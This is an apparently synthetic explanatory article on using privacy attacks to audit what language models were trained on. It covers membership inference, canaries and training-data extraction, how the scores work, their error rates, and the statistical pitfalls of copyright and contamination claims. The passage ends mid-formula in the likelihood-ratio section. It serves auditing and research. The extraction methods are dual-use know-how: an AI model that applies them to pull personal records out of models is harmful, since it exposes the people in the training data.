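# Privacy Attacks as Tools for Auditing What Language Models Know and Were Trained On

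## What privacy attacks measure and why auditors use them

A privacy attack recovers information about a language model's training data from the model itself. Three kinds matter here. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training data. Canary testing plants a randomly chosen string, the canary, in the training data and later checks the model for traces of it. Extraction gets the model to output training text word for word or nearly so. Security researchers devised these methods to show that models leak private records. Auditors, rights holders and other researchers now use them to find out whether a developer trained a model on a particular text, usually because the developer has not said or someone doubts its account.

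### Probability, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, give the example of "Mary had a little", after which a model might put a high probability on "lamb" and a low one on "the". To score an existing text, an auditor runs it through the model and reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next. The product of these is the probability of the whole text:

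$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Such products become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms. The loss of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, usually averaged over the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which undoes the logarithm. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base 2, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if every token had been one of four equally likely options.

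Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the training data, so a text used in training should have a lower loss than if it had been left out. Membership inference tries to detect this drop, which is usually small. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2, an early large model from OpenAI, had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on other text, even after about 12 passes over its data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure. They re-ran an official 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 7,814 matched pairs of documents, they chose by coin flip which one to insert and which to leave out. When a document was new to the model and inserted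 once, its loss fell by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), which makes each token about 2% more probable.

Loss varies far more between texts than it changes when a model trains on one of them. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent English model gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower loss than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in the training data. A low loss by itself is thus weak evidence that the model was trained on a text. Membership inference methods assign each text a membership score, which has to separate the slight effect of training from everything else that makes a text easy to predict.

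### The three instruments and where they came from

Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues inferred from published summary statistics whether a specific person's genome was in the underlying database. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to machine learning. They attacked classifiers built by commercial services at Google and Amazon, without knowing the algorithm or the models' structure. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using training records they knew. Then they trained another classifier to distinguish a shadow model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records, and applied that classifier to the target's outputs. For models built from 10,000 retail records,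 the median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On hospital discharge records it was over 70%. Learning that a patient's record helped train a model for a disease can reveal that the patient has the disease.

Researchers devised canaries so that developers could measure memorisation before releasing a model. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the canary "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and computed the total loss of that sentence and of the same sentence with every other possible number. The planted number had the lowest loss, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest was 18.56 bits, for a number that differed by one digit, which makes it about fifteen times less probable. Since the researchers had drawn the planted number at random, training is the only plausible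 explanation for its rank. They turned the ranking into a measure in bits called exposure, and Google used the method to test Smart Compose, an e-mail completion feature trained on millions of users' messages.

An investigator can use extraction without having a suspect text in hand. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large, varied set of samples from GPT-2 and looked for those with suspiciously high probability, for instance relative to the probability another language model gave them. They selected 1,800 candidates and, with help from GPT-2's creators, confirmed that over 600 were verbatim training text, including one person's full name, postal address, e-mail address and phone number. In the best configuration, 67% of candidates were confirmed as training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) puts the verified text at about 0.00001%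 of GPT-2's training set. It also found that existing extraction attacks recover far more training data than earlier studies had indicated. Researchers in those studies had trouble confirming matches because they often had no training set to search.

By then Song and Shmatikov (2018) had already turned one of these attacks into an audit. In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, they wanted to let people check whether a company had trained on their messages or comments, and cited the European Union's data protection regulation as a reason. Their auditor saw only a ranked list of likely words, without numerical probabilities. It noted how high the model ranked each word in a user's texts, and a classifier trained on shadow models used those ranks to judge whether the model had trained on that user's data. Relatively rare words were the most informative, because models ranked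 them much higher in contexts from the training data. On AUC, a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the method scored 1 for models trained on hundreds of users' data. With a single well-chosen query, it scored between 0.8 and 0.9. These models were small by present standards, and each user in the Reddit experiment had written at least 150 posts, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the method would detect one article among trillions of tokens.

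### What auditors want to know

Copyright disputes have drawn the most attention. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) name *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, *Doe v. GitHub* and *New York Times v. OpenAI* among the lawsuits that depend on what a model was trained on. They use the term "training data proof" for evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge. They think membership inference on ordinary texts cannot provide such proof, though they accept canaries and extraction under stated conditions.

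Other auditors worry about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Contamination can also mislead research on training methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which the training data contained the evaluation, and rewarding a model on spurious grounds then raised its score as much as rewarding correct answers. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) attempts to audit contamination using only a model's outputs.

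A developer may try to remove data from a finished model by unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if the data had never been there. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) covers audits of claims that unlearning has worked, which must show that data is absent rather than present. Finding no trace of the data is the reassuring result, but a weak test will find none whether or not the deletion worked.

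The broadest use of privacy attacks is to check a developer's provenance claim, a statement about which data did or did not go into a model. Yi and Li (2026) observe in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* that the developers of leading models rarely disclose such details, so auditors often have little to check. When a developer does make a claim, an auditor can look for model behaviour that contradicts it.

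These questions also range in scope, from a patient's single record to a newspaper's archive. Banaei and colleagues separate document-level questions from collection-level ones because an auditor can combine weak evidence across the documents in a collection, which isn't possible with a single document.

### The stages at which text enters a model

Developers train a model in stages, and a text can enter at any of them. In pre-training, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, papers and books. Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the mix of data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers blend high-quality general text with mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and instructions to strengthen particular skills without losing general ones. Post-training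 then turns the model into an assistant. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

Olmo 3's makers published its full training record, which shows how much the stages differ in size. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents and then post-training. The same document can appear in more than one stage. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *OLMo-Detect* that mid-training for the earlier OLMo 2 reused academic papers, encyclopedia pages and filtered web text from pre-training.

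The training stage does not by itself determine how easily an auditor can detect a text. Shi and colleagues compared 18 methods on OLMo 2 across all three stages, with members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best simple method had an average AUC of 0.59 on pre-training data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. They attribute the mid-training peak to the kind of text, since that set included curated maths problems, which were much easier to detect than anything else. Later stages do not necessarily erase traces of earlier training. When Banaei and colleagues put their models through the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect of a mid-training exposure remained.

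### Levels of access

With the least access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. The next level adds token probabilities, from which the auditor can compute a loss. Access to the weights, the model's learned parameters, allows exact scoring of any text and further training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls these black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and adds "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box auditors typically cannot see the training data. Wu and Cao instead reserve "grey-box" for an attacker who holds part of the training data. Because usage varies, it is safer to check what access an auditor had than to rely on the label.

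Most methods for scoring texts need token probabilities, but commercial services typically return only text. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists log-probabilities as unsupported. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, quotes an error message indicating the same for the GPT-5 series. A user on Google's forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. An auditor can instead estimate the probabilities by asking for the next word many times and counting the answers. Yi and Li drew 100 samples at each word in their main experiments. To limit the cost, they drew only 10 in a test that included commercial models.

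Full training records, such as those for Olmo 3, let an auditor search for a text directly. The auditor can then run privacy attacks to check whether the records are complete or to measure how well the attacks work.

### Error rates

A membership inference method gives each text a score, and the auditor calls every text above some threshold a member. Here are invented scores for ten texts whose status is known:

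| | Highest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Non-members | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the test flags four of the five members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, and one of the five non-members, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The member scores higher in 18 of the table's 25 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.72. But an auditor who could tolerate no false positives would have to set the threshold above 0.95, where the test flags no members.

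A p-value applies the same thinking to one result. It is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the model on the text. Suppose a disputed text scores 0.90 and, apart from the dispute, is just like the five non-members. Under the null hypothesis it is a sixth non-member, equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth. It ranked second, and the chance of ranking first or second is 2/6, so the p-value is 0.33. With only five comparison texts, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6. A p-value of 1% requires at least 99 comparison texts. Even then, it does not mean a 99% chance that the developer used the text, since that chance also depends on how likely such use was before the test.

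*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attack's average accuracy can mislead. A simple loss threshold tested on an image classifier was 60% accurate overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a 0.1% FPR it identified no members. AUC has the same weakness because it averages over every threshold, including those that wrongly flag more than half of non-members. It can also hide a good attack, since one that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses at the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5.

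In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues used a reference model that no outside auditor will have, a twin trained on the same data except for the substituted passages. With this reference, the test's AUC was 0.767. At a 1% FPR, it caught 3.8% of members with one threshold for all kinds of text and 16.5% with a separate threshold for each kind. If an auditor used the single threshold to screen 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data, the test would flag 38 members and 90 non-members, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

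## Stating the claim and the chance of a false accusation

Suppose a newspaper believes that a developer trained a model on one of its articles. The training data might contain the article exactly as published, a syndicated version with a new headline and a few changed words, two paragraphs quoted by a blogger, or a summary that shares no sentence with the original. Whether the accusation is true, and what kind of test could support it, depends on which of these the newspaper means. For some purposes, the exact wording hardly matters. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a leaked plan, where "Q2 2025 release" would reveal the same information as "Product launch in Q2, 2025".

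### What counts as a copy

Developers usually define membership by shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's developers looked for shared stretches of 50 characters and Llama 3's looked for shared runs of eight tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such rules capture what a model has learned. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave a model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the sequences where it reproduced the next 25 word for word. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted these from the data and trained a new model from scratch. When they had deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed about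 40%. When they also deleted every passage that shared a run of five tokens with a target, about 1% survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They checked a small random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of all of them in the training data.

Requiring a long run of n shared words therefore misses near-duplicates, while requiring only a short one lets ordinary phrases count as evidence. Duan and colleagues found that an average of 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred somewhere in the training set. The average was 39.3% for arXiv papers and 76.9% for code from GitHub. If one shared seven-word run were enough to make a text a member, many texts that the developer never collected would count as members.

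*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) instead proposes counting a sequence as a member if the training data contains a sequence of the same length within a stated distance of it. Under this definition, a text that the developer held out is not a valid non-member if a near copy remained in the training data. The auditor still has to choose and defend the distance, but both sides can then check the same claim.

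The claim that a model was trained on a sentence also leaves open how many copies were in the training data, and the evidence an auditor can expect is very different for one copy than for ten thousand. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up sentences from classic novels in the published training data of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Sentences from the middle of a book typically occurred tens of times, while famous lines had a median of 1,192 copies. These counts are minimums, because a copy with a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is a different token sequence and was not counted. Nik Khah then compared the two families' losses on the same sentence, to see whether the family with more copies had lower loss on it. Up to about a thousand copies it barely did, with a rank correlation of −0.08 in the clearer of two comparisons, where −1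 would be a perfect relation. Above that, loss did separate members from non-members, but nearly all such sentences were famous, and other things about famous text could explain the low loss.

### Texts that resemble a member

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) imagines how a developer would fight an accusation in court. An auditor gives the judge a list of records an attack has flagged and proof that the attack rarely flags non-members. The developer then produces records that resemble the flagged ones but are agreed by everyone to be non-members, and the judge runs the attack on those.

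The two researchers took the developer's role in a test with image classifiers. For each flagged image, they searched a separate public collection for pictures of the same class that the classifier represented internally in almost the same way. Against one classifier, an attack's FPR was 0.003% on ordinary non-members and more than 1,800 times higher on these look-alikes. The increase was smaller for other attacks. For the 2021 attack by Carlini and colleagues, the rate rose by a factor of between 3 and about 100, depending on the classifier. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these attacks can detect that a model has memorised something similar to a record, but can't reliably identify which record it was. They compare this with DNA evidence, where examiners calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population rather than among people in general.

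The look-alikes were chosen for their resemblance, so the inflated rates don't estimate how often an attack errs on a random non-member. The rates are still relevant to disputes, because a news article usually has close neighbours, such as agency copy and rival reports of the same event.

The experiments did not involve language models, where resemblance to a training text can raise or lower a score. Duan and colleagues took member texts and replaced one token in each with a random one. The simple loss test flagged none of them, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, because a single out-of-place token has a very high loss. When they instead swapped 5% of tokens for words of similar meaning, the test flagged about 2% of the texts. An auditor who has a slightly different version of a training text is therefore likely to miss it.

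Unedited text on a related subject can produce the opposite error. In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues trained the model on some arXiv papers and left others out. The left-out papers still became easier for the model to predict, by 0.0421 nats per token, because of the papers that were included. Including a paper itself added only 0.0232. An auditor who compared the model with its twin, without left-out arXiv papers as a control, would mistake the model's familiarity with the field for training on the paper.

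### Two worlds, with and without the text

Once the auditor has settled on a claim, they need a null hypothesis to reject. Zhang and colleagues point out that the hypothesis "the developer did not train the model on this text" leaves open what the developer trained on instead. It could cover every possible training set that lacks the text, including sets that contain a near copy.

A thought experiment makes the null hypothesis precise. Suppose the developer collected a dataset D that contains the text x. Before training, the developer tosses a fair coin. The developer removes x if the coin lands heads, which leaves a dataset D₀, and keeps x if it lands tails. The developer then trains the model on the resulting dataset. The null hypothesis is that the coin landed heads. Text is left out in similar ways in practice, such as when a crawler misses a page or a copyright filter removes it.

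Training itself involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, so the same D₀ could have produced many different models. The auditor picks a statistic T, such as the loss on x, and a set S of values that would lead to an accusation. The false positive rate is then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x)\in S\,\right]$$

where f is a model drawn from all those that training on D₀ could produce. The text stays fixed and the model varies. To estimate this rate directly, someone would have to train, say, 1,000 models on D₀, score x under each, and count the accusations. Other definitions vary other things. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) sets out one version that draws a new dataset each time and another that keeps the dataset fixed and only repeats the training, so two published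 FPRs may not measure the same chance.

An outsider can't train those 1,000 models, because the developer usually keeps the dataset secret, and often the training procedure too. Even with both, the cost would be prohibitive. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, none much larger than a billion parameters, to run a strong attack under laboratory conditions. The attack's AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no outsider can put a limit on the FPR when testing ordinary text against a production model.

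### One model and many texts

Auditors instead run the test on their one model, using many texts they know to be non-members. If the test flags 1% of these, they report an FPR of 1%. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show how far off this figure can be.

Suppose a model trained without x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, each with probability one half, depending on the training run. Its loss on every other non-member is 1. The auditor accuses the developer if the loss on x is below 0.5. On average, half of the models trained without x would lead to a false accusation, so the true FPR is one half. But the auditor has only one of these models. The auditor tests it on 1,000 other non-members, finds a loss of 1 every time, and estimates the FPR as zero. Testing more non-members wouldn't help, because only the loss on x varies between training runs.

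Real models are unlikely to be this erratic. Banaei and colleagues compared two official runs of the same OLMo 2 training stage that differed only in the order of the data. On texts neither run had used, the difference in loss had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token, about a third of the average effect of one exposure. Data order was therefore a modest source of error there. But both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, whereas someone auditing a commercial model doesn't know what else is in D₀. Hayes and colleagues also note that subtle changes between training runs can flip the verdict on a few texts, which has a large effect when a test flags only a few.

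### When publication changes the rest of the web

Another approach compares the published text with versions the author might have published instead. The argument is that if the model predicts the published version unusually well, it must have trained on that version. Earlier researchers suggested using the author's unpublished drafts as the alternatives.

However, a final version tends to be better written than its drafts, and a model may predict it more easily for that reason. When Nik Khah replaced one word in a novelist's sentence with a near-synonym, OLMo 2 models predicted the original more easily in more than nine pairs out of ten. The gap was the same, within the noise, whether a sentence had one copy in the training data or a hundred, so it reflected the author's choice of word.

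Zhang and colleagues then describe a case where quality plays no role. Suppose J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so that the first book was equally likely to be about Harry Potter or Leo Osborne. Suppose also that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data, which makes the null hypothesis true. The auditor compares the model's loss on the published text with its loss on the same text with the name changed to Leo Osborne throughout. The loss will very likely be lower on the published text, because the training data still includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter.

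The random draw would have made for a fair comparison if the rest of the training data didn't depend on the name, but after publication, reviews and fan pages repeated it. To get a correct FPR, someone would have to rewrite all the text that depends on the name, once for each possible name, and retrain the model each time. This problem doesn't arise for a canary that nobody reads or repeats, so Zhang and colleagues make an exception for rank tests on canaries. They also make an exception for extraction, because a model is unlikely to produce a long passage word for word by chance.

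The same problem has come up in litigation, where some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could have learned to do this from a book's Wikipedia page. A summary is therefore reasonable evidence that the developer trained on writing about the book, but weak evidence that it trained on the book's own text.

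Researchers have offered statistical replies to Zhang and colleagues' argument as it applies to tests that pool many texts. Zhang and colleagues do not object to using membership inference to pick out candidates that someone then checks by other means, and Rezaei and Liu likewise think it can guide an investigation.

### How many of the flags are wrong

Most flags can be wrong even at a low FPR, as with the OLMo 2 test, and how many are wrong depends heavily on how common members are among the texts. Take a test with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 1%. With 100 members among 1,000 texts, 9 of its 14 flags are false, but other mixtures give very different results:

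| Members among 1,000 texts | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 83% |

The test is the same in every row. Its TPR is 5 times its FPR, so a flag multiplies the odds that a text is a member by 5. Odds of 1 to 9, for example, become 5 to 9. In Banaei and colleagues' single-threshold test, the share of flags that were correct also rose with the share of members, from 0.8% when one text in 500 was a member to 17% when one in 20 was and 79% when half were.

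Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true share of members among the texts being tested, but an auditor often has some evidence about it. Before any test, an article on an open website that the developer's crawler is known to have visited is much more likely to be a member than an unpublished manuscript. Widening the search tends to lower the share of members. Rezaei and Liu observe that the number of members is fixed while the supply of non-members is practically unlimited, so screening more of the web will mostly add false flags.

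*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) controls the share of wrong flags directly. It measures how well each text fits the scores of known non-members, then adjusts for the number of texts tested. This control can greatly reduce the number of members found. Banaei and colleagues applied a similar procedure to their OLMo 2 model, aiming for no more than 5% of flags to be wrong. With the plain comparison to the twin model, the procedure identified no members, even when half the texts were members. With a score that allowed for the noise in each document, it identified an average of 54 of 4,832.

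### Inclusion and exclusion

So far the auditor has been trying to show that a text was in the training data. Sometimes the claim is instead that a text was absent, as when a developer promises that it left out a publisher's archive or that no benchmark questions reached the model. A lack of flags from the same test does not by itself confirm such a claim.

The lack of a flag is weak evidence that a text is a non-member. In the example, the test left 95 of the 100 members and 891 of the 900 non-members unflagged. An unflagged text therefore still has a chance of 95 in 986, or 9.6%, of being a member, compared with 10% before the test.

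A pass means more if the test would probably have caught a member. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers eight times each, the comparison with the twin detected 79% of them at a 1% FPR, though that figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs. At that rate, a pass would cut the chance of membership from 10% to about 2%. But it would be evidence only against the paper having been included eight or more times, and an outside auditor has no such twin. The methods that an outsider can use without a second model each caught at most 1.6% of the papers and other texts inserted once, at a 1% FPR, even though the same study measured a clear average effect of training on those texts.

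The auditor may also have a different version of the text from the one used in training. Researchers typically upload papers to arXiv as LaTeX, the code used to produce the PDF. Banaei and colleagues inserted text from the LaTeX, then scored text from the PDF of the same papers. The measured effect was about a third as large, with a wide margin of error.

A developer's exclusion claim can also be accurate under its own definition of membership even though the model learned the text from near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, which their models had almost certainly not seen, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. They replaced many of the tokens at random in some versions and switched letters between upper and lower case in others. No run of n tokens from the original remained, so an n-gram search of this training data would have found nothing.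 After further training on the garbled versions, many of the models could still complete the original word for word or nearly so. Someone who hears that a text was "not in the training data" should ask which definition of membership the developer used and whether it searched for near-duplicates.

### What to settle before querying the model

An auditor who chooses a definition or threshold after seeing the scores can unintentionally pick one that makes the accusation succeed. It is better to answer the following questions in writing before seeing the scores.

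1. Which version of the model is under audit, and which file of the text? The format matters, as the LaTeX example shows.
2. How close must a passage in the training data be to count as a copy, and how long must it be? Do quotations, translations or summaries count?
3. Is the claim that the text was in the data or that it was absent?
4. In the imagined world where the claim of training is false, what stays in the data? For a well-known book, the reviews and fan pages presumably do.
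5. Which non-members will serve for comparison, and how does the auditor know that the developer had neither them nor near copies of them?
6. Which score, threshold and random seed will the auditor use? *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) treats each random seed as a separate instance of an attack, because instances built by the same method can detect different members.
7. How many texts will the auditor test in total, including any that never appear in the accusation, and roughly what share of them are likely to be members?
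8. How often has the test caught members of the same kind, with a similar number of copies, in a model of similar size? If nobody has measured this, what will the auditor say when it flags nothing?

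## Scoring a single text

Suppose a model assigns the six tokens of a sentence log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.3, −4.0, −0.2, −6.0 and −0.5. Four of the tokens are easy to predict, but the third has a probability of about 1.8% and the fifth about 0.25%. Membership inference methods reduce a list like this to one number. They differ in which tokens they count and how they adjust for the text's difficulty.

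### Loss and compressed size

The simplest score is the loss. If $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ in a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, then

$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t$$

The log-probabilities in the example add up to −11.1, so the loss is 11.1/6 = 1.85. Training lowers the loss, so a low value counts as evidence of membership. The auditor needs only the probability of each token in the text.

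An ordinary sentence has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. Auditors can correct for this with little compute by using zlib, a standard file-compression program. Zlib shrinks repetitive text much more than unusual text, so the compressed size roughly measures a text's difficulty without depending on the audited model. The auditor divides the total loss by the compressed size in bytes. If the example compresses to 37 bytes, its ratio is 11.1/37 = 0.30. A phrase repeated fifty times has a very low loss but also compresses to very few bytes, so its ratio may not be unusually low.

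Duan and colleagues divide the average loss, rather than the total loss, by the compressed size. This tends to give longer texts lower ratios, because compressed size grows with length but average loss does not. An auditor who uses this ratio should compare texts of similar length.

### The least likely tokens

Most words in fluent prose are easy to predict whatever was in the training data. The Min-K% score therefore ignores them and averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities:

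$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\ell_t$$

where $S$ is the set of those tokens. The idea is that a new text usually contains a few words that the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text would have raised them. In the example, the lowest third consists of −4.0 and −6.0, so the score is −5.0. Another sentence with a log-probability of −1.85 at every token would have the same loss but a Min-K% score of −1.85, which is much more typical of a member. This score needs the same access as the loss.

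A low probability can mean different things in different places. After "Her sister's name is", hundreds of names are plausible and even the likeliest has a modest probability. After "Her Majesty the", one word dominates. Min-K%++ adjusts each token for this before picking out the lowest:

$$z_t=\frac{\ell_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the standard deviation is 1, a token with a log-probability of −4.0 has an adjusted value of +1.0 where the mean is −5.0, as it might be for a name, and −3.5 where the mean is −0.5. To calculate these values, the auditor needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which a service that returns only the few most likely tokens does not provide.

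Banaei and colleagues tested a simpler variant that averages $\ell_t-\mu_t$ over all tokens. On their OLMo 2 model it had an AUC of 0.566, compared with 0.559 for Min-K%++ and 0.527 for Min-K%. They infer that adjusting the score at each position helps more than selecting the hardest tokens, although the margins of error overlap. On the OLMo-Detect benchmark, which did not match texts for difficulty, Min-K% did better than Min-K%++.

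### Comparison with altered neighbours

An auditor can also compare a text with slightly altered copies of itself. The auditor replaces a few words in each copy with plausible alternatives, which a second language model can suggest, and then measures how far the original's loss lies below the copies' average:

$$N(x)=L(x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

If the neighbours of the example have an average loss of 2.30, its score is 1.85 − 2.30 = −0.45. Training on a text should lower its own loss more than that of its neighbours, so a strongly negative score counts as evidence of membership. But Nik Khah's test with near-synonyms showed that models usually assign a higher probability to a novelist's own word, whether or not they were trained on the text. A gap of −0.45 is therefore informative only if known non-members typically have smaller gaps. The method needs token probabilities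 for the text and for every neighbour, so using 25 neighbours takes 26 times as much computation as calculating the loss of the text alone.

### Comparison with a reference model

Another language model is a better guide to difficulty than a compression program. The auditor scores the text with both models and subtracts:

$$R(x)=L_{\text{ref}}(x)-L(x)$$

If a reference model has a loss of 1.95 on the example, the score is 0.10, meaning the audited model makes each token about 10% more probable on average. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the effect of the text's difficulty to the extent that the two models differ only in whether they trained on it. If the reference model also trained on the text, the subtraction also removes the evidence that the audited model did.

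Suitable reference models are hard to find. Duan and colleagues tried several public models as references for Pythia. Most worked poorly, and so did a combination of all of them. A good reference would have been trained on different documents of the same kind, but developers gather much of their data from the same web.

Banaei and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. The AUC was 0.603 when they used the released checkpoint from just before the training stage they were testing. It rose to 0.745 with a model that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data mixture in a different order, and to 0.767 with their exact twin. An outsider following a published recipe might hope to match the Allen Institute's model, but would first have to reconstruct the data mixture, so 0.745 is an optimistic estimate of the AUC they would get.

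They also divided the reference score by its standard error, estimated from how much the difference between the models varied across tokens. Against the twin, this raised the TPR at a 1% FPR from 3.8% to 8.8%. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the TPR rose from 16.5% to 31.4%. This score still needs a threshold set on comparable non-members and shouldn't be treated as an ordinary z-score. The textbook cut-off for a 1% FPR is 2.33, but 48% of the non-members exceeded it, because training on related documents had made them more probable too.

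### How the scores perform

Duan and colleagues tested five of these scores on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The models had trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text that comes with a held-out test set. The researchers took members from the training set and non-members from the test set, and cut each text to at most 200 words. No score achieved an AUC above 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the highest AUC was 0.72. Detection was slightly easier on larger models and slightly harder when duplicates had been removed from the training data.

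The table gives their results for the 12-billion-parameter model on a sample of the whole Pile, next to Banaei and colleagues' results for documents that OLMo 2 was trained on once.

| Score | What the auditor needs | AUC, Pythia 12B | AUC, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Probability of each token in the text | 0.513 | 0.519 |
| Loss and zlib | The same | 0.515 | 0.517 |
| Min-K% | The same | 0.521 | 0.527 |
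| Min-K%++ | Probability of every possible token | not tested | 0.559 |
| Altered neighbours | Token probabilities for the text and its neighbours | 0.511 | not tested |
| Reference model | Token probabilities from two models | 0.558 | 0.603 to 0.767 |

The studies used different models and chose their non-members differently, yet they got very similar results with the scores that need no second model. An AUC of 0.52 means a randomly chosen member outranks a randomly chosen non-member 52 times in 100. Banaei and colleagues had enough documents to show that most of these scores do slightly better than chance, but an advantage that small is useless for judging a single article.

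Short excerpts may explain some of the weakness. Banaei and colleagues took arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens and scored opening passages of different lengths against the twin. The AUC rose from 0.587 with 16 tokens to 0.726 with 4,096. Scoring the rest of each paper added almost nothing. By that point, random variation between tokens had largely averaged out, but the papers still differed in how much the training run had changed their loss.

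### The likelihood ratio attack

A single reference model can estimate what loss to expect without training on the text, but not how much that loss varies between training runs or what loss to expect if the text was in the data. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimates all three by training many reference models. For a text $x$, it works as follows.

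1. The auditor gathers a large pool of documents of the kind the developer used, including $x$, and trains many models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models therefore train on $x$.
2. The auditor records the loss on $x$ under every model and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on $x$ and another to the losses of the rest.
3. The auditor measures the loss on $x$ under the model being audited and divides the height of the "trained on $x$" curve at that loss by the height of the other curve.
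4. If the ratio exceeds a threshold set on known non-members, the auditor calls $x$ a member.

In symbols, the score is

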